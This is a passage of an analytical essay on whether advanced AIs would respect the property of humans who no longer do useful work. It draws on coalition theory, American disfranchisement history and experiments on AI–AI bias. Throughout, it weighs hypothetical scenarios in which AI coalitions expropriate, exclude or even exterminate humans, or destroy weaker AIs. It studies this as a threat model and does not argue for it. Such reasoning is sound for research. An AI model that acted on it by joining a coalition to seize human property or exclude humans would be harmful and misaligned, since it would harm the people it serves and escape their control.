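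Hanson also mentioned fear of precedent, but as one consideration among several. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires AIs to keep buying human labour, while Assadi's would still hold if humans were idle and lived off their land and shares. Assadi's argument is about the protected group, so humans might lose every vote and still keep what they own.

### Why AIs might respect the property of useless humans

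A **focal point** is a rule or boundary that people coordinate on because each expects the others to do so. Assadi thinks secure property is one. If some AIs seized everything humans owned, every other AI would have to consider whether it might be next. Even an AI that felt safe could end up worse off, because others would work and invest less if they thought someone might take the proceeds, leaving less for it to buy.

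Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a war against Alaska. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because taking Alaskans' property would destroy trust in property everywhere.

The example is persuasive partly because Alaska might not be the last victim. Any 49 states could do the same to the remaining one, so after Alaska, the other 48 could turn on Wyoming. Filan objected that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan, while an AI that does all the valuable work is in a different position from a human who does none.

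Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. According to the figures he gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. Assadi acknowledges that Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time. A bigger problem is that the Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the farms and factories. We would expect output to collapse in that case, but the collapse is weak evidence about the effects of taking property from people who produce nothing.

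Even a slightly alarming precedent could be enough to protect humans. Suppose an AI whose own property is safe would add 5% to its wealth by joining the seizure. If the seizure created more than about a 5% chance that the AI would later lose everything, it would do better to leave humans alone. If humans owned so little that the AI would gain only 1%, a 1% chance would be enough. But if AIs were certain that the seizure wouldn't affect their own safety, even a tiny gain would tempt them.

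### Three other places to draw the line

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily move to a different focal point. He considers three alternatives: property rights for a single superintelligent AI, for those with superhuman skill at coordination, or for all AIs and no humans.

A single AI that could defeat everyone and run the economy alone would not need to worry about alarming other AIs by excluding humans. Assadi thinks this would require a sudden acceleration in which AIs rapidly improved their own software. Whether that happens depends partly on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If the number is above 1, each improvement can speed up the next. He thinks there may be about an even chance that it has been above 1 recently, but past progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not grow fast enough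 during a sudden acceleration. He puts the chance of such an acceleration at 5–10%.

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that it is hard to predict whether one AI or many will dominate. They add that several AIs might become one anyway, by merging or by jointly building a successor to pursue their combined goals.

AIs with superhuman coordination might make a pact among themselves and expropriate everyone who couldn't join. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because they hide information or cannot bind their future selves. AIs would then have to judge one another by past behaviour, including how they had treated humans. He also points out that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man is safe from expropriation. If AIs differed in their ability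 to coordinate, some of them could not join the pact either, and those that could might worry about later AIs that coordinated even better.

The simplest alternative is to protect all AIs and no humans. Assadi answers that most natural divisions of the world don't lead to war, let alone extermination, and that conflicts might arise between groups that each contain humans and AIs. He also thinks denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs more prominent. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the French killed.

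This is the weakest of his three replies. AIs could take human property without a war of extermination, especially if humans were too weak to fight. Even if groups rarely go to war along a given boundary, they might still be able to use it to decide whose property counts.

### The farmer, the hen and the ageing AI

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this third alternative. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't think him a thief and refuse to do business with him. Similarly, an AI that saw another AI take human property might learn nothing about whether its own property was safe. If AIs could also inspect each other's minds, they would have less need to infer intentions from past behavior.

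They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. We can predict that the human residents would take over, though not when. They think a world where AIs have nearly all the ability and humans own nearly everything would be just as unstable.

Assadi responds to comparisons with animals by arguing that animals cannot understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans understand trade and property, so AIs could include them in at least the simpler parts of the system.

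Filan replied that animals do understand something like not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Humans do not spare pigs to set a good example for future AIs. Assadi said that animals don't respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them. AIs, however, would know that more capable AIs were coming. Filan's impression, though, is that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. If that is right, it suggests that people can foresee a stronger successor without worrying about the precedent they are setting.

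Filan also proposed that AIs could protect everyone who still does useful work, whether human or AI, and exclude everyone who doesn't. A weak but useful AI would then have no immediate reason to identify with humans. Assadi answered that the weak AI will one day be obsolete too, living on accumulated property as humans do, and will then regret having helped establish that those who are no longer useful can be robbed.

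This reply depends on AIs expecting to become obsolete and caring about what happens to them afterwards. An AI that could keep upgrading itself might never become obsolete. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thinks it would be easier to design AIs for upgrading than to alter human brains, which weren't designed for it. An AI that was content for its successor to pursue its aims might also not care whether its own savings were safe.

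Assadi suggests that AIs too strong to ever be next might still fear a strike by the others. Suppose the strongest AIs pay weaker ones 40 units a year, and seizing human property would bring in 5 units a year. If the seizure made the weaker AIs demand 15% more to cover their risk, wages would rise by 6 units and the seizure would lose money.

Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi countered that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. Assadi also argued that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strongest AIs would have to rebuild the models they had destroyed. Neither had much evidence about how hard it would be to protect the computers.

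### Weingast's game

The disagreement is about what a group expects to happen to it after it lets another group be wronged. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem of this kind. A ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of only one. Together the groups can stop him from violating anyone's rights, but he may be able to win over one while he wrongs the other.

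Suppose the ruler is a powerful AI bloc, and the two groups are weaker AIs and humans. Suppose also that each group starts the year with 8 units (all numbers here are invented). The ruler takes 3 from humans, keeps 2 and gives 1 to the weaker AIs. A group that challenges the ruler loses 1 unit, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups take part.

If nobody challenges the ruler, the weaker AIs have 9 units and humans have 5. If both groups challenge the ruler, humans keep their property and each group ends up with 7. Humans would prefer this, but the weaker AIs would rather have 9. If humans challenged the ruler alone, they would fail and be left with 4, so they do nothing.

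The weaker AIs may choose differently if the situation can recur. Suppose they expect humans to abandon them later if they abandon humans now, which would let the ruler take 3 units from them every year. Abandoning humans then gives them 9 units this year and 5 a year afterwards, while helping gives them 7 this year and 8 a year afterwards. They should help if they value next year's income at least 40% as much as this year's.

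But the AIs might expect the ruler to keep robbing only humans. They would then get 9 every year and never help the humans. This expectation can also be self-fulfilling, because the ruler keeps 2 units whichever group he robs, so he has no reason to switch. He would have a reason to rob both, but that might unite them against him. The payoffs therefore don't settle whether Assadi or Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

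A law can help by making clear in advance which acts everyone should resist. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, apply this idea to the administrators who carry out a government's orders. If human rights laws are common knowledge, each administrator can better predict whether the others will refuse an illegal order. AIs that staffed courts and police forces might coordinate in the same way, but a law that explicitly protected only AIs could coordinate them just as well.

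Humans in this game can support the weaker AIs in return, whereas Assadi wants humans to be safe even if their support is worthless. If it is worthless, the weaker AIs would need help from other AIs, and the treatment of humans would matter only as evidence of whether that help would come. Filan raised the possibility that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of attempting some expropriation, and that the first attempt would make others more likely. If 100 AI blocs each had that chance independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be 39%. Assadi agreed that Filan's scenario was somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police each other to protect the system.

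### When the next arrangement is unstable

Even if the weaker AIs would gain from robbing humans, they might refuse because of what would follow. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin generalise the reasoning behind their model of ruling coalitions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2008; journal version 2012). In their general model, each possible arrangement of society determines what everyone receives and who can change the arrangement. If people are patient enough, an arrangement lasts unless those with the power to change it prefer another lasting arrangement.

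The paper's example has an elite, a middle class and three possible regimes. It gives only the order of the payoffs, so the numbers here are invented.

| Regime | Elite's yearly payoff | Middle class's yearly payoff | Who chooses next year's regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | 5 | 2 | Elite |
| Constitutional monarchy | 8 | 5 | Middle class |
| Democracy | 2 | 8 | Middle class |

Both groups are better off under constitutional monarchy than under absolute monarchy, because the middle class feels secure enough to invest and the elite collects more tax. But once the middle class has the power to change the system, it will choose democracy. An elite that starts in an absolute monarchy and allows reform gets 8 for one year and 2 a year after that.

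If the elite values each year's income at 80% of the previous year's, reform is worth 8 + 8 = 16 in total and refusing it is worth 25, so the elite refuses. It would accept reform only if it valued each year's income at less than half of the previous year's. Both groups would prefer constitutional monarchy, but absolute monarchy persists because constitutional monarchy would not last.

The same reasoning can protect humans. In the next example, also with invented numbers, both AI groups must agree before anyone can take human property. Once humans are excluded, the stronger group can act without the weaker group's agreement.

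| Whose property the order defends | Humans | Weaker AIs | Stronger AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| All AIs' | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| Only the stronger AIs' | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The weaker AIs would gain 3 units a year if the process stopped after humans lost their property. But the stronger AIs would go on to take everything, so the weaker AIs would have 33 units for one year and nothing afterwards. They would refuse unless they valued next year's income at less than about 9% of this year's.

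Now suppose the stronger AIs need the weaker ones' work and would produce only 60 without them. They would no longer want to exclude the weaker AIs too, so an order that protected only AIs would last. Both AI groups would gain from moving to it and humans would lose everything, so humans are safer when AIs cannot trust each other.

The model is also a partial answer to the argument about the city of mice. A large gap between ownership and power makes an arrangement unstable only if the powerful also have an alternative that they expect to last. Humans who took a city from mice would have one, because they already have laws and property among themselves, but AIs that had always relied on a legal system shared with humans might not, at least at first.

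We can use the same payoffs to test Assadi's point about obsolescence. Suppose the stronger AIs will need the weaker ones for some years, and after that will take their property if humans have already lost theirs. If humans have kept their property, the weaker AIs will keep theirs too and still receive 30 a year after they stop working. Weaker AIs that discount the future by 5% a year would refuse to rob humans if they expected to be obsolete within 46 years. With a discount of 20%, they would refuse only if they expected to be obsolete within 10 years.

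These figures favor Assadi's argument because they are based on the assumption that sparing humans guarantees the weaker AIs' safety. If the strongest AIs would rob obsolete AIs regardless of what had happened to humans, the weaker AIs might as well take their share now.

### Black voters in the South

Racial slavery is an obvious objection to Assadi. For generations, white Americans held Black people as property while keeping secure property rights among themselves. Race gave them a clear boundary, so they could exploit one group without fearing they would be enslaved next.

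Assadi could reply that enslaved people had never belonged to the same property system as their owners. He told Filan that the ice cream seller is safe from Amazon provided both began in the same system. The disfranchisement of Black voters in the American South is a test that avoids this objection, because they had already been inside the selectorate. Black men voted in large numbers during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops were stationed in the region. The states later took the vote away from most of them, so we can ask whether white voters lost their rights as well.

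The change began before the main laws. *A Poll Tax by Any Other Name* (Jones, Troesken and Walsh, 2012) compares turnout in Mississippi counties with different proportions of Black residents. In 1876, turnout was slightly higher where more residents were Black. By 1888 it was much lower in those counties, and in 1892 and 1904 the pattern implied that almost no one would have voted in a county with only Black residents. These are inferences from county totals, because the election returns did not separate voters by race.

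Between 1877 and 1910, Southern states introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and confusing ballot rules. V. O. Key argued in 1949 that these laws mostly confirmed what violence, fraud and intimidation had already achieved. In 1974, the historian J. Morgan Kousser compared turnout just before and just after the laws passed and concluded that they were essential to disfranchisement. Jones and colleagues find that both the laws and the earlier methods mattered, and estimate that the laws brought complete disfranchisement forward by about 10 to 13 years.

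Louisiana's constitution of 1898 cut the number of registered Black voters from 130,000 to 5,000 by 1900 and 1,000 by 1904, according to the Equal Justice Initiative. White registration also fell by 40% in two years, according to Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*.

White voters suffered too because the federal Constitution prohibited the law from mentioning race. Louisiana instead required voters to be literate or own at least $300 of property. This would also have excluded many poor whites, so the state added a "grandfather clause". According to Medina's *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*, the clause exempted men who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867 and their adult male descendants. Few Black men in Louisiana qualified, and only 111 registered under it, according to 64 Parishes. But many poor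 whites did not use the exemption either.

After the Supreme Court struck down the grandfather clause in 1915, Louisiana looked for a way to exclude Black voters without losing white ones. In 1921 it adopted an "understanding clause", which required applicants to give an interpretation of a passage from the state constitution that officials judged reasonable. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White 2021) finds that in parishes that used the clause, Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points while white registration hardly changed. Most of the drop must have come well after 1921, because very few Black voters were registered when the state adopted the clause.

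| Measure | Black voters | White voters |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana registration, about two years after the 1898 constitution | Down 96% | Down 40% |
| Louisiana parishes that used the understanding clause | Down nearly 30 points | Little change |
| Voting across the South | Down 65% | Down 26% |

The last row comes from San Francisco University High School's *Disenfranchisement by the numbers*, which dates the declines to 1895. That date is doubtful because Louisiana and several other states had not yet passed their main laws, but the sizes of the declines are plausible. History Matters similarly reports that the restrictions together cut Black voting by almost two-thirds and all voting by more than a third.

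So exclusion did spread to some members of the group it was supposed to benefit. A poor white man in Louisiana in 1898 would have been right to fear for his vote. White Republicans also lost, even if they could still vote, because they had relied on Black votes to win elections. But exclusion did not keep spreading until only a small elite could vote, and in Louisiana the later method was more selective than the earlier one.

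White voters' fear for their own rights also did not bring Black voters back into the electorate. Black registration rose gradually after 1910, but Wright finds that it had little political effect in the South until the federal Voting Rights Act of 1965. White Southerners tolerated this exclusion for more than half a century, until federal legislation ended it.

This was mainly an exclusion from voting, so it doesn't directly test Assadi's claim about property. Poor whites and Black citizens who lost the vote could still own land, though the law protected Black owners much less. The motive also differed. *De Jure and de Facto Determinants of Power* (Bertocchi and Dimico 2012) finds that disfranchisement in Mississippi was more intense where a Black majority threatened the power of white elites. Assadi's humans would threaten nobody, so AIs would have less to gain by excluding them. But the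 case counts against his general mechanism, because most white voters accepted the removal of a large group of fellow citizens without concluding that they had to defend that group to protect themselves.

### Boundaries at which exclusion stops

A boundary threatens those inside it mainly if they could later end up outside it. A white voter might lose his property or fail a literacy test, but he would not become Black. If AIs took property from whoever was no longer useful, most of them could expect to lose theirs eventually, but if they took it only from humans, even obsolete AIs could expect to keep theirs. Assadi's argument is therefore much stronger against a boundary based on usefulness or skill than against one between AIs and humans.

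The boundary also has to be easy to apply accurately. Louisiana's literacy and property rules were poor substitutes for race, so they also disenfranchised many white men. The understanding clause excluded fewer white voters because officials could apply it differently to each applicant. If AIs had to identify humans indirectly, such as by speed of thought or exam performance, they might exclude some weak AIs by mistake. Weak AIs would therefore have good reason to oppose the test, unless they trusted whoever administered it.

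People tend to learn from a precedent when they resemble its victims. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and made treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's administration still removed them from their land. Assadi argues that this was irrational because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and so prolonged costly wars. But other Native Americans had reason to lose trust because they resembled the Cherokee, whereas white settlers did not conclude that the government would take their farms next.

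Laws could give AIs and humans the same standing by protecting all owners under the same rules. Wallis and North (2013) describe impersonal rules, which treat everyone the same in both content and enforcement, as central to secure property rights. If courts protected owners without asking whether they were human or AI, AIs could not rob humans without first changing the law to distinguish between the two. Every AI would then have to consider what other distinctions the law might draw. But Wallis and North also note that many societies cannot create and enforce impersonal rules. The American South kept courts and property law while treating Black citizens differently.

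Even a clear and permanent boundary between humans and AIs may not hold if the strongest AIs would gain from excluding other AIs too and the rest could not stop them. Weaker AIs would then still have reason to defend humans.

Assadi does not think property rights would make humans completely safe. He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be around 5–10% if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that a single AI could do everything it needed alone.

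## Where the line of exclusion would fall

In most of the examples so far, the line falls between AIs and humans. We can call this the human line. But a coalition that wants to share the spoils among fewer members could draw the line elsewhere. It could favour the AIs made by one company, or the residents of one region, whether human or AI. Humans are in special danger only if a coalition has some reason to prefer the human line to all the others.

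### Marks that outsiders cannot acquire

Under Riker's size principle, a coalition gains by staying small. In a committee of five, the members can agree by name on who is in the coalition, but a coalition of millions needs a rule for telling members from outsiders. The political scientist James Fearon (1999), in *Why Ethnic Politics and “Pork” Tend to Go Together*, argues that the rule should depend on something outsiders cannot acquire. By "pork" he means divisible benefits that nearly everyone wants, such as government jobs and contracts. If a government gives jobs to supporters of one party, people who want jobs will join the party and dilute everyone's share. Outsiders cannot do this when the jobs go to one ethnic group, because membership depends on who their parents were.

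Fearon illustrates this with a game. Each resident votes for a social category, anything from "used car salesmen" to "human beings". The category with the most votes wins $10 million, and its members split the money equally, however they voted. Residents therefore look for a category that includes them, can win, and has as few other members as possible. The hardest category to beat is the smallest one that contains a majority and is closed to everyone else.

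Suppose there are 1,000 residents, and a category with 501 members wins $10 million to split equally. Each member gets almost $20,000. If outsiders can meet the requirements for membership by spending $12,500, they will keep joining until there are 800 members, each getting $12,500. The coalition can stay small only if joining is expensive or impossible.

Coalitions sometimes change their membership rule when too many outsiders learn to satisfy it. Fearon quotes Donald Horowitz's account of seventeenth-century North America, where the English were at first called "Christians" and enslaved Africans "heathens". Some Africans then became Christians, and baptism could have freed them if religion had remained the test. After about 1680, a distinction between whites and blacks replaced the religious one.

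Being an AI fits Fearon's argument even better than ethnicity does, since no human can become an AI by converting, marrying or learning a language. Stopping humans from acting through AIs may be harder. The economist Francesco Caselli points out that outsiders will try to infiltrate a winning coalition, for example by applying for land titles or government jobs, and that ethnic identity makes them easier to detect. A human who could not hold land might arrange for a friendly AI to hold it for her. The coalition would then have to check both whether each owner was an AI and what it did with its property.

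Excluding humans also would not stop the coalition's members from multiplying. If every copy of an AI received an equal share, each bloc could take more by copying itself, and the share per copy would fall just as it does when outsiders join. To prevent this, the AIs would have to limit copying or give each bloc a fixed share. Either would require an agreement about divisions among AIs, which excluding humans would not provide.

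Fearon considers why coalitions competing for pork rarely divide men from women, even though the sexes are easy to tell apart, few people can change sides, and one sex has a slight majority. He suggests the reason is that men and women share households, though he acknowledges that some scholars would say men already monopolise the spoils almost everywhere. Sharing might protect humans too, because an AI that pooled its income with human business partners would lose part of whatever a coalition of AIs took from them.

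The evidence in Fearon's paper is loose. He notes that ethnic coalitions are more common in American city politics, which is largely about jobs and contracts, than in national politics, but admits he doesn't know how well such patterns would hold under closer study. Across 81 countries, those with more ethnic groups tended to have larger governments relative to their economies, but the relationship was not statistically significant once he accounted for income.

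### When the human line is the right size

The border between Zambia and Malawi provides a better test. The Chewa and Tumbuka peoples live on both sides of it, and the cultural differences between them are the same in both countries. Yet they are allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi. *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (Posner, 2004) attributes this to the groups' size relative to each country's population. Both groups are large enough in Malawi to be useful bases for a political coalition, but they are small in Zambia, so a politician there gains little by setting one against the other.

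The comparison shows that the cultural difference did not by itself make the two groups enemies. It cannot completely isolate the effect of size, because Zambia and Malawi also differ in other ways. But it supports Fearon's point that people can recognise a division, such as eye colour in the United States, without organising their politics around it.

We can apply this to a society of humans and AIs by putting AIs into Fearon's game. Suppose there are again 1,000 residents and $10 million to share, or $10,000 each if everyone is included. The table shows what each AI gains if only AIs share the money, and how much more it could gain in a bare majority of 501 AIs.

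| AIs among 1,000 residents | Each AI's share if only AIs are paid | Gain over paying everyone | Further gain from a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $16,667 | 67% | 20% |
| 750 | $13,333 | 33% | 50% |
| 900 | $11,111 | 11% | 80% |
| 990 | $10,101 | 1% | 98% |

When AIs are 60% of the order, excluding all humans gives the AIs a majority and a large gain. Excluding some AIs as well would help the remaining AIs somewhat more, but a suitable dividing line would be hard to find. An all-AI group would need more than five-sixths of the AIs to have a majority, so it would have to exclude fewer than 100 of them. "All AIs except those made by the smallest company" might work if that company had made fewer than 100.

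When AIs are 99% of the order, excluding humans raises each AI's share by only 1%. Any group with slightly more than half of the AIs could nearly double its members' shares by excluding everyone else. AIs would then have much more reason to split by maker, hardware or region served than to unite against humans.

Fearon describes a similar change in India. The state of Madras had large Tamil and Telugu populations, and differences among the Telugus mattered little in politics. After a separate Telugu state was created in 1953, politics there quickly divided along lines of caste, region and religion. Telugus still wanted the spoils of government, but being Telugu no longer distinguished those who got them from those who did not.

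In Fearon's game, a line between humans and AIs works against AIs while they are a minority. If 400 of the 1,000 residents are AIs, the 600 humans can exclude them and take $16,667 each. Once AIs are the majority, they can gain by excluding humans, but they gain less as they approach the whole population. In the calculations from selectorate theory, too, the temptation to exclude humans was strongest while humans were a large minority.

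A contest among AIs would not necessarily be good for the last ten humans. A coalition of one company's models would exclude the humans along with all other companies' models. But the humans would be one of many excluded groups, and some small groups might find it useful to ally, as the Chewas and Tumbukas did in Zambia.

This result depends on the money being a common prize that the winners divide equally. If humans were 1% of the population but owned 30% of the wealth, AIs could increase their own wealth by 43% by taking it. AIs would then gain from drawing the line between themselves and humans, however few humans there were. A small human population is safer from this motive if it is also fairly poor.

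The size of any AI majority also depends on whom the law counts as a member. A society with 100 humans and 9,900 copies of three AI models is 99% AI if each copy is a member. If each model is a single member, the society is 3% AI, and the human majority could exclude AIs for not being human.

Groups can also divide because they want different policies. Fearon's example is the choice of an official language, where nearly everyone prefers their own. A majority that agrees on such an issue doesn't need to keep outsiders from joining, because new supporters take nothing away from existing members. If all 990 AIs wanted to turn farmland over to data centres, the ten humans would lose the vote even if the AIs were divided over money. The humans would have to persuade some AIs to change their minds or make the policy harder to carry out. The division between humans and AIs could therefore remain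 important on issues where AIs agree with each other and disagree with humans.

### How a line becomes the obvious one

A line that would create a coalition of the right size works only if enough members settle on it. In Fearon's game, a small category can win if everyone else fails to agree on an alternative. He gives the example of a Kenyan election in which the Luos and Kikuyus failed to combine against a president from the smaller Kalenjin group. Once people expect politics to divide along a certain line, no individual gains by organising around a different one. The line that AIs inherited might therefore matter more than the one that would benefit them most.

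This gives some support to Assadi's claim that denying AIs rights makes the line between humans and AIs more salient. A law that lets humans but not AIs own property gives every AI the same grievance against humans. It also requires courts and registries to record who is human, and AIs that later took power could use those records to identify humans. The American bills that define "person" to exclude AI would have this effect if AIs ever became political actors.

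Assadi doesn't think culture already divides AIs from humans. He finds the values of most leading models closer to his own than the average human's are. But similar values would not rule out exclusion. White Southerners in the United States excluded Black Southerners even though the two groups shared much of their culture. Chewas and Tumbukas are political rivals in Malawi and allies in Zambia, though the cultural differences between them are no greater in Malawi.

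His argument about how AIs enter society seems stronger. He thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society than if varied AIs gradually join organisations that also include humans. He considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the clearest historical case of a complete expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and they had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with.

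Assadi expects AIs to enter gradually because their abilities are so uneven. A model that can solve math olympiad problems may be unable to change a light bulb, so AIs and humans will have reason to work together for some time. This would give them shared interests that cut across the division between humans and AIs. Legal rights would make these partnerships easier, since an AI that can own shares can be a partner in a firm.

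But AIs with rights would still be distinguishable from humans. Black men in the South had the vote, and whites still used race to take it away. Giving AIs rights would remove one reason for them to organise against humans, but they could still use the difference to exclude humans if another reason appeared.

### How people bargain with players labelled AI

An experiment suggests that people already consider the line between humans and AIs when they form coalitions. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed the play of 2,234 people recruited online in the United States. In each of ten rounds, groups of three could divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A deal became final once at least two players had held it for ten seconds. The points lost value over time,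 and each player's bonus depended on one randomly chosen round.

Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent as either human or AI, and the labels stayed the same throughout. Players didn't know their own labels, so those labelled AI had no reason to play differently from anyone else. Any systematic difference in earnings therefore came from how their opponents responded to the label.

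In groups that contained both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled human. Players labelled human had a place in the final deal 88.2% of the time, but players labelled AI only 83.5% of the time. When they were included, they earned £0.87, while included players labelled human earned £1.00. These smaller payments accounted for 71% of the earnings gap, and being left out more often accounted for the other 29%.

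Players labelled human who faced one human and one AI opponent initially offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. When they ended up in a two-player deal, it was with the human 63% of the time. The earnings gap persisted when all three players agreed and showed little sign of narrowing over the ten rounds.

Players labelled AI received fewer points and were included less often, although coalition theory predicts that a partner who accepts less will be more popular. People who made two-player deals with them kept only slightly more points than people who made deals with humans (5.37 against 5.26), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label seems to have made players less willing to share with a partner without clearly increasing what they kept by choosing that partner.

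Across all the groups, 58% of the rounds with an agreement and complete records still ended in a deal among all three players, although any two could have taken everything. The human line affected how players divided the points more than who received any. Godazgar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same type of game in which women also earned less than men, but mostly because the other players left them out.

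The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labelled human as when two were labelled AI. It was about the same whether the instructions described the AIs as independent agents or as representatives of people, although the results do not rule out a modest difference. If people treat AI representatives this way outside the laboratory, humans who bargain through AIs may also get worse terms.

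Every player was human, so the experiment cannot show how AIs would treat humans or each other. When players labelled AI faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, they chose each about equally often in two-player deals. This is not evidence against solidarity among AIs, because these players were people who didn't know they had been labelled AI. About 9% of those asked said they had doubted that the supposed AIs were real. The study is better evidence about an early mixed society, in which humans still have the majority and AIs are learning what to expect from them.

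### Whether language models favour other models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied AIs' own choices in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write alternatives. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, given one description by a human and one by a model, without being told who wrote either. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick the first item.

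Laurito and colleagues had thirteen research assistants make similar choices, to check whether the models' descriptions were simply better. The table shows how often people and models chose the item a model had described.

| Items | GPT-4's descriptions: people | GPT-4's descriptions: models | GPT-3.5's descriptions: people | GPT-3.5's descriptions: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
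| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models preferred machine-written descriptions more strongly than people did in every case except GPT-3.5's film summaries. The difference was largest for products, where people usually preferred the human description. Only six people judged each type of item, so Laurito and colleagues treat the human figures as preliminary.

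These results do not show that the models recognised other AIs and took their side. Yu (2025) points out in a published reply, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models may simply like a certain style. Some of the human descriptions may also have been less polished. The comparison with human judges partly answers this second objection, but people and models could disagree about what counts as good writing without either being loyal to its own kind.

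If models favour all AIs, coalition theory would put the line of exclusion between humans and AIs, but if each model mainly favours its own writing, AIs would divide into blocs. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the original data to test whether models chose their own descriptions more often than we would expect from each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general habits.

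Żatuchin found that a model's own descriptions had an advantage of only 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points but could easily have missed one of three. He also found no sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both made by OpenAI, favoured each other. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question bears on its business. He reanalysed the old experiment, so his work doesn't tell us whether the main result would appear again with newer models.

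Other experiments do find divisions among AIs. According to Żatuchin's review, Awuni and colleagues found that models judging answers gave those from their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no model judged its own work. Philipp and colleagues found an advantage of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within the Gemma family. Models favour their own answers less consistently. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. Present behaviour thus provides some basis for both a line between humans and AIs and lines between model families, though these tests examined how models judge text, not how they divide power.

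Models can also reproduce the language of group loyalty. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and some that had, wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about others. But this bias favours whoever "we" refers to, so it doesn't show whether a model would count other AIs as part of its group.

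If AIs rewarded anything that read like AI writing, humans could get the same reward by having an AI write for them. Laurito and colleagues worry that this would impose a "gate tax" on people who had to pay for a good model, and would disadvantage those who couldn't or wouldn't. That would be unfair, but AI-like writing is, in Fearon's terms, a mark that outsiders can acquire, so it could not keep humans out for long. AIs that wanted to exclude humans would need to check who was behind the text, much as the colonists needed a test that people could not pass by being baptized.

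The AIs would also need to be willing to give something up for each other. A model gives up nothing by recommending one product over another, but a coalition member may have to share resources with a partner or risk its own deletion to prevent the partner's. A model could choose AI-written advertisements nine times out of ten and still abandon another AI if a human offered it more.

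## Rivalries among AIs and humans as a deciding partner

If AIs would abandon one another for a better offer, humans may be able to survive by making such offers. Pluralism, an old tradition in political science, holds that weak groups are fairly safe in a society with many overlapping disputes, because each group wins some and loses others, and no majority lasts long enough to ruin its opponents.

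### Madison's large republic

The best-known argument for this comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787), an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, united by some passion or interest, whose aims threaten other people's rights or the good of the whole. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction is more dangerous because popular government lets it sacrifice everyone else. Madison did not expect morality or religion to restrain it.

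His remedy was a large republic. A bigger society contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for attacking anyone's rights. Even if a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. People planning something unjust also distrust each other, and this distrust hampers them more when the plan needs more people.

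A society with a million copies of three AI models would be small in Madison's sense, because it might contain only three AI factions. Copies that could exchange messages instantly could also act together much more easily than farmers in thirteen states did. And a variety of factions doesn't protect a group that most of them are content to exclude. The United States had many factions and still kept slavery until 1865.

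### Divisions that cut across the human line

Pluralists therefore care about how the factions overlap as well as how many there are. A **cross-cutting division** is a conflict in which each side includes both humans and AIs. Suppose 60 AIs and 40 humans live in two regions, north and south, that compete for public money. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of distributing the AIs and humans between the regions.

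| Distribution | Votes, north to south | Result if only AIs could vote |
|---|---|---|
| All humans north, all AIs south | 40 to 60 | South wins, 60 to 0 |
| North has 25 AIs and 20 humans | 45 to 55 | South wins, 35 to 25 |
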